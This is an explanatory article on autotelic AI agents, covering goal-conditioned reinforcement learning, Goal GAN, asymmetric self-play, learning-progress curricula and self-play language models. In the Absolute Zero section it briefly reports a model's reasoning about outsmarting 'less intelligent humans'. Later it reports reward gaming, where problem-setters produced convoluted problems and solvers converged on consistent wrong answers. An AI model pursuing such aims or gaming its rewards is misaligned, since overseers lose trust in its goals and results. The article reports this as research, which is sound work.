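# Autotelic agents: AI systems that invent their own goals under a fixed drive

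## What an autotelic agent is: drives, goals and rewards

An autotelic agent is an artificial learning system that sets its own goals, practises them and measures its own success. For example, a robot arm might practise pushing a box to one corner of a table and then switch to stacking, without an engineer having asked for either. A designer, not the agent, usually decides in advance what makes a goal worth setting. The designer does this by building in a drive, which is a criterion, such as gaining competence or reaching unfamiliar outcomes, that favours some goals over others. The drive stays fixed while the agent's goals change during training.

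The methods behind autotelic agents come from developmental robotics, which builds robots as models of how children learn, and reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys work that combines the two fields and proposes definitions for it.

### From one reward to many goals

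In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives a description of the current situation, the state *s*. For a robot arm, the state might be the angles of its joints and the positions of nearby objects. The agent picks an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state *s′*, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The engineer specifies what the agent should achieve by writing the reward function *R(s, a, s′)*, which computes this number. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward *i* steps away is multiplied by γ^*i*, where γ is a constant no greater than 1. With γ at 0.98, a reward fifty steps away counts about 36% as much as an immediate one.

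A single reward function defines a single task. A robot that has learned to push a box to the left edge of a table is not much use to someone who wants the box on the right. Multi-goal reinforcement learning therefore uses a family of reward functions, one for each goal. It also uses a goal-conditioned policy, which picks an action based on both the current state and the current goal.

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair *(z_g, R_g)*. Here *z_g* is a compact description of the outcome, in a form that a neural network can take as input, and *R_g* is a goal-achievement function that measures whether, or how far, the agent has reached that outcome. A goal needs both parts because the policy uses the description to distinguish one goal from another, and the description has no consequences unless the function measures success.

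A goal's description and achievement function can both be simple, as in the example of the box on the table. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a box five centimetres wide to a target spot inside a 30-centimetre square. Each goal's description is the spot's three coordinates. The achievement function checks whether the box is within a fixed distance of the spot, and the team counted an attempt as a success if the box ended less than 7 cm away. The reward is −1 at every step until the box is there. Other systems describe goals with a picture of the desired scene, or with a sentence such as "grow any blue object", in which case the achievement function is a classifier that returns yes or no.

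The survey took its idea of a goal from psychology, where Andrew Elliot and James Fryer had defined one as a cognitive representation of a future object that an organism "is committed to approach or avoid". The computational version keeps the representation, but in practice the commitment only means that the goal description is one of the policy's inputs for the length of an attempt. This is much less than the word "commitment" suggests in a person.

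### The autotelic loop

An autotelic agent learns by repeating the same cycle many thousands of times. Colas and colleagues describe one version of it as follows.

1. The agent observes the starting state.
2. Its goal selector picks a goal from the goal space, the set of all goals the agent is able to represent. Some systems have a separate goal generator that first produces the candidates.
3. The goal-conditioned policy acts on that goal until the attempt ends, and the agent stores every step in memory.
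4. The agent draws a batch of old steps from memory and relabels them, attaching goals other than the ones it was pursuing at the time.
5. It scores each step with the achievement function of the goal now attached.
6. It updates the policy on those scores. It then updates the goal selector and, if the designer has made them learnable, the goal descriptions and achievement functions too.

Step 5 differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward comes from outside and the agent never has access to the function that computes it. An autotelic agent has an internal reward function, so it can score any stored attempt against any goal it can represent.

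That makes the relabelling in step 4 possible. Suppose the goal is a spot 10 cm to the right of the box, and the arm knocks the box 12 cm to the left. The agent gets a reward of −1 at every step, the same as if it had done nothing, so a standard algorithm learns almost nothing from the attempt. But the same movements are a good example of how to push a box 12 cm to the left. So the agent stores the attempt under both the original goal and the one it happened to reach, and learns from both. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not how the box slides.

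The gain from relabelling can be very large. Andrychowicz and colleagues built a toy problem from a row of bits, in which each action flips one bit and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target pattern. Without relabelling, their learner solved rows of up to 13 bits, which have about 8,000 possible patterns. With relabelling, it solved rows of 50 bits, which have about a million billion. They also tested a robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a spot out of reach, and picking up a box and holding it in the air. The algorithm solved none of them without relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it. When the team replaced the −1 with a more informative reward based on the distance to the target, both versions failed on every task, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box. The arm also learned faster when it practised many target positions than when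 it practised only one, so training on many goals is worthwhile even for an engineer who cares about a single goal.

The arm was still not autotelic, because the experimenters' software drew the target positions at random and the arm pursued whichever ones it was given. The experiments showed that a learner with many goals and its own means of scoring them can learn a lot from failure. This matters for an agent that invents its own goals, because it will fail often.

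Autotelic agents are hard to evaluate because there is no agreed list of tasks to test them on. Experimenters use proxies instead. They measure how much of the environment an agent has reached, or test it on goals held back during training. Colas and colleagues concede that testing on held-back goals is biased towards the goals the experimenter thinks relevant.

### Where the drive comes in

The drive acts on the goal selector. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that computes two numbers after each attempt at a goal. The policy learns from the first, which measures how well the attempt reached its goal. The goal selector uses the second, the intrinsic reward, which estimates how much there was to gain from choosing that goal.

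An agent's score on a goal and its intrinsic reward for choosing that goal often differ. If the drive is for improvement, a robot that puts the box on target every time has a perfect score on its goal but gets no intrinsic reward for choosing that target again, because it has nothing left to learn there. A robot that used to miss by 30 cm and now misses by 20 cm is still failing at its goal, but it gets a good intrinsic reward for choosing that target. In the simplest designs, the selector draws goals uniformly at random, so a goal only has to lie inside the goal space, whose limits the designer has usually set.

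Some built-in drives involve no goals. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* distinguishes knowledge-based from competence-based motivation, and only competence-based motivation makes an agent autotelic.

Knowledge-based motivation rewards an agent for meeting situations that its knowledge does not cover well, such as events it predicted wrongly or states it has seldom visited. A common formula gives a reward of α/√N for a state the agent has visited N times, so the hundredth visit is rewarded a tenth as much as the first. The agent may explore widely as it seeks whatever is still surprising, but it never represents an outcome and then tries to bring it about. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried this formula on their arm with eleven values of α, and the arm made some progress on sliding the puck and none on the other two tasks. This suggests that novelty is a weak substitute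 for having a goal and a way to score it. But it is one experiment with one learning algorithm, and the arm's targets still came from outside, so it is weak evidence about which drive is better in general.

Competence-based motivation rewards an agent for mastering goals it has set itself. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe an agent that decides at two levels, on two time scales. At the upper level it chooses a goal, which they call a mental action rather than a physical one. At the lower level it chooses movements to reach that goal. When time runs out, a motivation module measures the gap between the goal and the result, and the reward for choosing the goal depends on that gap. Rewarding competence can produce quite different behaviour from rewarding prediction, because an agent may be able to predict something it can't control. For example, it may learn exactly when a lamp on a timer will come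 on but have no way of switching it.

A competence drive depends only on how the agent's attempts at a goal go, such as how hard the goal is or how quickly performance on it is improving (its learning progress). The content of the goal does not matter, so stacking blocks and knocking them over are equally worth doing if their learning curves have the same shape.

### Four things to learn or to be given

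An agent that sets its own goals needs four components besides its policy. The designer can build in each one or let the agent learn it. The examples again use the box-pushing arm.

- **Goal descriptions:** the compact form in which the agent represents a goal. For the arm, three coordinates.
- **The range of valid goals:** which descriptions count as goals and which do not. For the arm, the points inside the square.
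- **The selection rule:** how the agent decides which goal to pursue next. The arm has none of its own.
- **The achievement test:** the function that scores success. For the arm, a distance and a threshold.

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic even if it only selects its goals. The designer may supply the other three components, and few of the systems in their survey learn all four. This definition is easy to meet. The arm would meet it if the experimenters moved the random draw of target positions from their software into the arm's own program, although it would behave exactly as before. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the definition can stretch, and apply it to Agent57, a reinforcement learning algorithm that picks, at the start of each episode, how to weigh the reward from its task against a built-in reward for exploring. Agent57's makers never mentioned goals, but it counts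 as autotelic if one reads the weighting as a goal and treats the mechanism that picks it as part of the agent.

The same survey opens with a more demanding description of autotelic agents, as ones that can learn to represent, generate, select and solve their own problems. An agent that fully met that description would depend on its designer much less than the arm does. Most existing systems lie somewhere between the two. The phrase "sets its own goals" applies to all of them, so it helps to ask which of the four components a particular system's designer wrote.

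### The history of the word

"Autotelic" comes from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, end or purpose. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi applied the word to activities. For the book *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety*, he and a team of graduate students studied chess, rock climbing, dancing to rock music, and surgery, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. Autotelic experiences were the ones people wanted for their own sake, as opposed to "exotelic" activities done for a reward. Csikszentmihalyi called the absorbed enjoyment that goes with autotelic experiences flow, and traced it to a match between challenge and skill. People become anxious when the challenge is too great and bored when it is too small, so it has to keep rising as their skill grows with practice.

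The roboticist Luc Steels brought the idea into artificial intelligence in "The Autotelic Principle" (2004). In a companion essay on education, *The Architecture of Flow*, he complains that designers completely steer the development of existing agents through the data and reward functions they prepare. He proposed instead an agent that tracks its own skill, estimates the challenge of a task, and raises or lowers that challenge to keep the two in balance. The agent should also shake up its challenge levels from time to time, since otherwise it may settle into a comfortable routine and miss the chance to reach higher levels. The designer still chooses what the agent ultimately seeks, which in this case is the balance of challenge and skill that Steels selected.

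The survey by Colas and colleagues, whose journal version appeared in 2022, linked the word "autotelic" to goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, and researchers still use it that way. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes autotelic methods as ones that let agents "generate, select, and practice their own goals".

The meaning of "autotelic" has shifted. For Csikszentmihalyi, an activity was autotelic if people did it for its own sake. For Steels, the word meant that the motivating force comes from the individual and not from outside rewards. By the time of the survey, it described an agent that generates its own goals and learning signals. Doing something for its own sake is different from choosing one's own goals. A climber can enjoy a route for its own sake even if a coach picked it, and an agent can pick all its own goals but pursue each of them only for the sake of the drive.

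Oudeyer and Kaplan give an example of motivation that is internal but extrinsic. A child loves tennis, does not much like cycling, and has to cycle to get to the court. The motive for the ride comes from the child, but the ride serves something else. An autotelic agent might pursue its goals for their own sake, as the child plays tennis, or all of its goals might serve something else, as the ride does. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) treats setting one's own goals and learning from one's own signals as enough for autonomy, while other accounts require more. The agent chooses its goals and changes them as it learns, but the drive by which it chooses them is fixed and normally made by someone else, so it is an open question whose goals they are.

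## Generating goals of the right difficulty: Goal GAN and its descendants

An agent that draws its goals at random wastes most of its practice. For example, a simulated four-legged robot that cannot walk yet will almost never reach targets it picks at random in a ten-metre square, so it learns almost nothing. Later, once it reaches the nearby targets every time, it learns little from practising those either. It learns most from goals of intermediate difficulty, which it reaches sometimes but not always.

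*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018) introduced Goal GAN, a method that gives an agent a drive for goals of the right difficulty. The experiments are small by today's standards, but language models that write their own training problems now learn under nearly the same criterion.

### How Goal GAN finds its goals

A goal in Goal GAN is a target position, and the achievement function checks whether the agent has come within a fixed distance of it. The reward is 1 on arrival, which ends the attempt, and 0 until then. The agent's average reward on a goal g is therefore its probability of getting there within the time limit, R(g). A goal counts as intermediate if

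0.1 ≤ R(g) ≤ 0.9

The agent estimates R(g) from its latest attempts, and it has at most four for most goals. Four attempts can only give a success rate of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so any lower limit under 25% and any upper limit over 75% would select the same goals. In practice, a goal qualifies if the agent has succeeded at it at least once and failed at least once.

This only sorts goals that the agent has already tried. To get new ones, Florensa and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other, best known as a way of producing realistic images. The discriminator D learns to recognise intermediate goals. The generator G turns a few random numbers z into a goal, and learns to produce goals that the discriminator cannot tell from real intermediate ones. Each old goal g has a label y, which is 1 if the goal was intermediate and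 0 if it was not. Training adjusts the discriminator to make this sum small:

y(D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)² + (D(G(z)) + 1)²

The first term pulls the discriminator's output towards 1 on intermediate goals. The other two pull it towards −1, the second on unsuitable goals and the third on goals the generator has just produced. The generator's training pushes D(G(z)) towards 0. A standard GAN lacks the second term and learns only from examples worth imitating. Learning from unsuitable goals as well helps because few goals are intermediate at any one time.

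Each round of training has five steps.

1. The agent collects goals to practise. Two thirds come from the generator and one third from a store of old goals, which keeps the agent from forgetting what it has learned.
2. It practises them and updates its policy.
3. It labels each goal by its success rate.
4. It trains the discriminator and the generator on the labels.
5. It adds the new goals to the store, except those very close to a goal already there.

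The first round needs a different source of goals, because an untrained agent succeeds at almost nothing. Florensa and colleagues let the untrained policy move about, recorded the positions it reached, and trained the generator to produce those positions as goals.

### What the experiments found

In the main test, a simulated "ant", a four-legged robot with eight joints, had to learn to reach any point in an open square and, in a second experiment, any point in a U-shaped maze. Goal GAN raised the ant's average success faster than four alternatives did. With uniformly random goals, the ant did very badly. With random goals and a reward based on distance to the target, it learned to stand still, much as the robot arm of Andrychowicz and colleagues learned not to touch its box. SAGG-RIAC, an older method that divides the goal space into regions, and asymmetric self-play, in which one agent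 sets tasks for another, both did better than random goals but worse than Goal GAN. Florensa and colleagues adapted these two methods themselves and concede that self-play was not designed for this problem, so the ranking should be treated with some caution.

As the ant improved, the generated goals formed a growing ring around its starting point in the open square and advanced along the corridor in the maze. Another experiment replaced the ant with a simple moving point in a maze with several branching paths, which gave the agent several frontiers to work on at once. The point's coverage, meaning its average success over all reachable goals, was 0.014 at iteration 1, 0.53 at iteration 10, 0.78 at iteration 30 and 0.98 at iteration 100.

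Florensa and colleagues tested whether these goals helped merely because they spread outwards, whatever their difficulty, by training the GAN on every goal the agent had attempted, without the difficulty labels. The goals still spread, because the method adds random noise to each one, but the ant learned more slowly. Tying goals to the agent's current ability therefore does help.

However, only about 20% of the goals in the ant maze had the intended difficulty, a figure that seems to include old goals from the store. This was still enough for Goal GAN to nearly match a far more resource-intensive procedure that drew reachable positions at random and kept only those that passed the difficulty test.

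### What the designer supplied

Goal GAN needs a fair amount of help from the designer, although Florensa and colleagues say that it needs no prior knowledge of the environment. They chose the goal space, which consists of two of the 41 numbers that describe the ant's state. They also chose the distance test, the two thresholds, and the overall objective of average success over all goals in the space, and they gave the ant the direction and distance to its current target. Because only the ant's position counts, nothing in this set-up could lead it to practise jumping or turning on the spot for its own sake.

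The distance test can be the hardest of these to get right. Two points on opposite sides of a maze wall are close in a straight line, but an agent may need many steps to get from one to the other. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019) therefore trained a network to estimate how many steps an agent needs to get from one state to another, and used that estimate as the distance. The agent then learns part of its own achievement function, though the designer still decides how close it must get for a goal to count as reached.

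Goal GAN generates goals only in a limited sense, because every goal is a point in a space that the designer defined in advance. The generator can output a point that no earlier attempt aimed at, but not a new kind of goal, such as crossing the maze without touching a wall. The comparison procedure found equally suitable goals by sampling points at random and discarding most of them. Goal GAN's generator is best seen as a more efficient, learned way of doing the same thing, so its role is closer to selecting goals than to inventing them.

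Goal GAN can, however, discover which goals are reachable without being given their location. In another experiment, the agent could reach only a thin strip of the goal space, and the strip's share of the space shrank as the team added dimensions. Random goals became almost useless, while Goal GAN kept producing goals inside the strip and its performance fell much less.

The intermediate-difficulty criterion can keep selecting goals that depend on chance, such as calling a coin toss, because their difficulty never changes. Selecting goals by learning progress is meant to avoid this. Florensa and colleagues tried it on the ant and found that it worked about as well as their own criterion, but learning progress took more attempts to estimate.

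### Setting a goal by reaching it first

Asymmetric self-play removes the need for a separate goal space. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) split one agent into two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and then stops. Bob must either undo what Alice did or, after a reset, repeat it. In one maze, for example, Alice might open a door and switch off the light, and Bob would have to put everything back. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

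R_B = −γt_B and R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

where γ is only a scaling constant. If Alice needs 10 steps and Bob needs 40, Alice gets 30γ. If Bob is as quick as Alice, Alice gets nothing. Long tasks cost Alice reward, so its best strategy is to find the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. The price is that the method works only where actions are reversible or the environment can start again from the same state.

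In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a simulated robot arm purely in this way. Alice rearranged objects on a table and received a reward of 5 whenever Bob failed to reproduce the arrangement. Every goal was achievable, because Alice had just achieved it, and Bob could learn from Alice's movements after failing. Bob went on to stack blocks, set a table and solve simple puzzles, tasks the team had not included in its training. This is good evidence that self-set goals can prepare an agent for goals that people care about. But the designers still restricted the goals. A goal was invalid if no object had moved or if one had fallen off the table, and Alice lost 3 points for leaving objects outside a marked area.

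Both families have practical problems. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, write that Goal GAN is unstable and its generator can drift far from anything reachable, while the balance between Alice and Bob is hard to maintain. Their alternative trains a network to predict the agent's chance of success at any goal. A set of candidate goals then moves towards goals with an intermediate chance of success, and the candidates repel one another so they stay spread out. On hard mazes, this method reached more of the goal space than earlier ones. Medium difficulty worked best of the five settings they compared, which supports the original criterion.

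### Language models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the criterion to language models. One model plays two roles, a proposer that writes programming problems and a solver that attempts them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The system runs the programs in Python to get the answers, so the proposer does not have to work them out.

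If r is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

- 0, if r = 0 or r = 1
- 1 − r, otherwise

This reward differs from Goal GAN's criterion, which treats all intermediate goals alike. A problem solved once in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875, and one solved seven times earns 0.125. The formula gives the most reward to problems that the solver hardly ever solves, although Zhao and colleagues say that problems of moderate difficulty get the most. It also uses the success rate at one moment, not its change over time, although they describe the proposer as maximising learning progress.

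A coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its combined average on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, which was trained on 57,000 curated problems. The coding model's mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

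"Zero" in the title means zero curated problems. The model had already learned from a lot of human text and code, and the researchers wrote the prompts, the three problem types and the validity checks. To pass the checks, a program had to run without errors, avoid certain risky software packages and give the same output when run twice.

The drive may have contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer and only prompted it for problems, the average score of a second 7-billion-parameter model fell only slightly, from 46.8 to 45.4. When they stopped showing the proposer its earlier problems, which new ones were supposed to differ from, the average fell to 43.8. In this test, showing earlier problems mattered more than rewarding the right difficulty, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that it helps by keeping the problems varied.

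They also report some worrying passages in the written reasoning of a Llama model trained this way. In one, the model wrote of an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The reward was unrelated to any such aim, and a stray passage is weak evidence that the model had one.

### When the problems stop being useful

Later studies found that self-set problems often get worse as training goes on. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model set itself theorems to prove in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs, so that it could work up to about 3,300 hard problems the researchers had supplied. When the problem-setter's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the problem-setter drifted into writing long, convoluted statements of the form "A or B or C". Eventually more than 80%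 of its problems had this form, compared with under 10% of the supplied ones. These problems earned reward because they were solvable and suitably difficult, but they did little to help the solver with the supplied problems.

Bailey and colleagues fixed this with a "Guide", a copy of the model that scores each problem for relevance and clarity. The problem-setter's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. With the Guide, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The Guide accounts for only a small part of this result. The projected final solve rate was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it, and the team treats differences below about 1.1 points with caution. The researchers set the Guide's standards by reading the problems from a long trial run and instructing it to give lower scores for the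 flaws they noticed.

Problems can also become too alike. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) studied R-Zero, a system in which one language model, the proposer, sets mathematics problems for another, the solver. R-Zero has no outside check on the answers, so it relies on how often the solver agrees with itself. If a is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is the smaller of a and 1 − a when a is between 0.3 and 0.7, and zero otherwise. R-Zero also penalises repeated wording, but variety still collapsed between the first and second rounds, and measures of surface wording did not detect it. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the larger proposer's problems fell within the difficulty window.

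Dineen and colleagues recovered some of the variety by blocking a random quarter of the proposer's vocabulary, chosen anew for each batch. The share of problems in the window rose to 17.6%, and the solver's average score rose from 39.4 to 43.8. On a model half the size, blocking a quarter of the vocabulary hurt, and only a lighter version helped. The method also did not solve a deeper problem with the reward. A solver's answers to a problem may disagree because the problem is hard or because it makes no sense, and R-Zero's reward is the same in both cases. With or without the blocking, only about a third of the proposers' own answers were correct by the end.

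An outside check on problems matters a great deal. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a loop like Absolute Zero's, with and without the filter that admits only programs that run and give the same output twice. The model began with 14% accuracy at predicting outputs. Accuracy rose to between 67 and 71% with the filter, but without it fell below 1% under all four combinations of rewards tested. When the reward was for agreement, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time. When the reward was for matching the true output, the training set filled with programs that had no stable output to match.

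Even with the filter, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were usable late in training, and progress stopped once the model had exhausted its stock of old ones. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes such stagnation to a shortage of new learnable information rather than to badly tuned rewards. If so, no formula for difficulty would be enough by itself to sustain learning.

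*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) is an apparent counterexample. It compared 300 self-posed optimisation problems with 300 from an existing training set and found that the self-posed ones were more varied. But it measured variety by counting words and pairs of words, and surface measures like these did not detect the collapse in R-Zero. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) calls varied wording that hides repeated content a "diversity illusion".

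As of November 2026, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) still lists the collapse of variety as an open problem and attributes it to proposers favouring clean, familiar tasks like those in their original training data. It also notes that success rates can measure difficulty only where answers can be checked. A task such as interpreting a subtle metaphor has no agreed success rate to keep between 0.1 and 0.9.

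## Learning progress as the drive that selects goals

An agent driven by learning progress favours goals on which its success rate is changing. Unlike an agent that seeks intermediate difficulty, it soon stops trying to predict coin tosses, because practice does not make it better at predicting them.

Learning progress (LP) on a goal is the difference between the agent's success rates in two recent windows of attempts:

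LP = |C_recent − C_earlier|

C is competence, the share of attempts in a window that succeed. If the agent succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts and then 50 of the next 100, its learning progress is 0.20. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so a drop in competence counts as much as an equal rise.

Ideally, the agent would choose the goal on which it is about to improve most. It cannot observe future improvement, so it uses the recent change in its performance as a guide.

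### How the agent turns progress into a choice

The goal selector usually treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays among several slot machines without knowing which pays best. Each goal is a machine, and its payout is the agent's current learning progress. A common rule selects goal *i* with probability

P(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × LP_i / (sum of LP over all goals)

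where N is the number of goals and ε is the share of choices that the agent makes at random. It needs some random choices because payouts shift as it learns, and a goal that was too hard last week may have become learnable.

Suppose an agent has four goals and makes 20% of its choices at random.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
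| A: mastered | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 5% |
| B: impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| C: learnable | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 85% |
| D: coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 5% |

Goal GAN's criterion, a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9, accepts both C and D, so an agent using it would waste about half its practice on D, the coin. Learning progress picks out only C.

Suppose that while the agent practises C, its success rate on A drops from 0.98 to 0.80. Neural networks often lose old skills like this, because training on one task alters connections that other tasks rely on. Because the selector uses the absolute value of the change, A scores 0.18 and its chance of selection rises from 5% to 43%, close to the 47% for C, so the agent soon practises A again. If the selector counted only improvements, A would score 0 and its chance would stay at 5%.

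Some designers want the agent to spend more time on things it does badly. DECSTR, a simulated block-stacking robot described in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (2020), multiplies learning progress by one minus the success rate. C then scores 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 and A scores 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.036. Leaving aside random choices, C's share of the practice rises from 53% to 74%.

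### From predicting the world to controlling it

Learning progress originally meant improvement in prediction. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning system for this improvement. His proposal avoids a problem with the simpler method of rewarding prediction errors, which can leave a system stuck watching something like television static that never becomes predictable. Oudeyer, Kaplan and others later used progress in prediction to model how infants choose what to explore.

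An agent that explores this way still chooses among movements, and most movements achieve little. Forestier and colleagues point out that a robot that drives around a room at random will seldom touch the ball in it. If the robot instead chooses where the ball should go and looks for a movement that sends it there, much more of its practice involves the ball. SAGG-RIAC, the method in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013), therefore selects goals by progress in competence, drawing more of them from the regions of the goal space where the agent's competence is changing fastest.

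### The robot experiments

Forestier and colleagues tested progress in competence on a real robot, a humanoid torso with one working arm in front of two joysticks. The right joystick steered a toy robot that could knock a tennis ball around an arena, and moving the ball triggered lights and sounds. The humanoid had to discover all this by itself. Each of fifteen objects had its own goals, such as moving a joystick along a certain path. Eight of the objects were decoys that the humanoid could not affect.

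On each trial, the robot chose an object based on its learning progress with that object, drew a random goal for it and made a five-second movement. It measured progress by checking whether its latest result came closer to the current goal than the result it had got for the most similar earlier goal.

In these first experiments, from 2017, choosing objects by learning progress worked about as well as choosing them at random. Both methods were much better than practising only with the ball, which was no better than waving the arm aimlessly. But each method had only three runs of 5,000 trials, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

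Forestier and colleagues collected much more data for the 2022 journal version. They ran each method up to 23 times on the robot, 100 times in a simulation of an arm with sticks and toys, and 42 times in the video game Minecraft, where the agent had to find a pickaxe, break through blocks and push a cart. The table shows the median share of possible positions that each method reached, except for the cart, where it shows the number of different outcomes.

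| Object | One target only | Random object | Learning progress | Order set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic stick (simulation) | 0% | 36% | 61% | 67% |
| Pickaxe (Minecraft) | 7% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Cart (Minecraft) | 0 | 162 | 360 | 787 |
| Right joystick (robot) | 0.4% | 11% | 18% | 17% |
| Light (robot) | 0.2% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 2.2% |

Learning progress did better than random choice on all five, and on the robot it matched or beat a sequence that the researchers had designed with full knowledge of the task. Agents that practised only the final target failed because they almost never reached it. In Minecraft, random behaviour did not move the cart once in 800,000 episodes. But an agent found the pickaxe in about 10% of attempts when it practised moving around, broke blocks in about 1% when it practised with the pickaxe, and got to the cart in about 8% when it practised on blocks.

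When Forestier and colleagues removed the decoys from the simulation, choosing goals at random led to about as much exploration as choosing them by learning progress. Learning progress seems to have helped mainly by steering the agent away from things it could not control. Other design decisions had larger effects. A design that included giving each object its own goals, instead of combining all objects into one large goal, raised exploration of the magnetic stick from about 10% to 60%. Varying a movement only from the moment the object starts to move raised it from 13% to 62%.

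*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) applied the same drive to a single neural network that learned several kinds of goal. A simulated arm could reach for a point, push a cube, pick it up and place it, or stack it on another. The agent tested itself in 10% of its episodes, without the random variation it used for exploring, and computed its learning progress from the results. It used learning progress to choose which kind of goal to practise and which kind to assign when it relabelled old attempts from memory.

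The agent learned to reach, then to push, then to place and stack, an order nobody had specified. Around episode 80,000 of one run, it began to lose its skill at placing. Its learning progress on that task went up, and it practised placing more.

Colas and colleagues then tested recovery from damage by shifting the arm's perception of one cube partway through training. CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, while an otherwise identical agent that chose goals at random needed 78,000. The advantage over random choice also grew as the number of impossible goals increased from zero to four to seven.

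### Progress compared with difficulty

Random choice is easy to beat, and these experiments do not show that learning progress is better than intermediate difficulty. Florensa and colleagues found the two about equally good for their four-legged robot, but its task had little of the randomness that makes difficulty misleading.

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes a realistic case where selecting tasks by difficulty is misleading. An agent built at OpenAI had to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on request. One of them, jungle planks, is available only if the agent starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, even a perfect agent succeeds at most 20% of the time, so selecting tasks by difficulty would keep choosing this one after the agent had mastered it.

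When it chose goals by learning progress, the agent learned to obtain 82 items with a success rate above 5%, compared with 17 when it chose goals uniformly at random. Part of this gain came from an extra reward for picking up items that the agent could not yet obtain reliably, which the uniform version lacked. When the researchers counted only improvements as learning progress, and not losses, the agent repeatedly forgot and rediscovered a large share of the items. They report only one run of each version because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they found that results varied little between runs.

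In the most direct comparison, *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) trained agents on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Choosing goals by learning progress worked better than choosing uniformly at random or choosing goals of intermediate difficulty, for both types of agent they tested. This is good evidence for learning progress where goals vary widely in difficulty and build on one another, although it comes from one game and five runs per method.

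Many methods for training language models nevertheless choose problems by difficulty. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes a "standard bandit pattern" in which a selector estimates each problem's value and favours the most valuable problems, often those the model solves about half the time. *Actor-Curator* (2026) derives one such value, 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The formula approximates how strongly training on a problem will change the model. In the four-goal example, it gives both C and D the highest possible score, 1, although practice on D teaches the agent nothing.

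### Noise and the cost of tracking many goals

Measuring a change in success rate takes many more attempts than measuring the rate itself. If the agent uses windows of 25 attempts, its success rate on the coin toss will differ between two windows by chance, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or about 0.14. The average absolute difference is about 0.11, so the coin toss will appear to show more than half as much progress as goal C. Windows of 400 attempts reduce this false progress to about 0.03, but by the time the agent has made 800 attempts, the earlier ones provide little evidence of what it can learn now. Kanitscheider and colleagues show that the error is smallest for windows of intermediate length.

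Long windows are affordable for four goals but not for thousands. With 25,000 goals, 800 attempts at each would come to 20 million.

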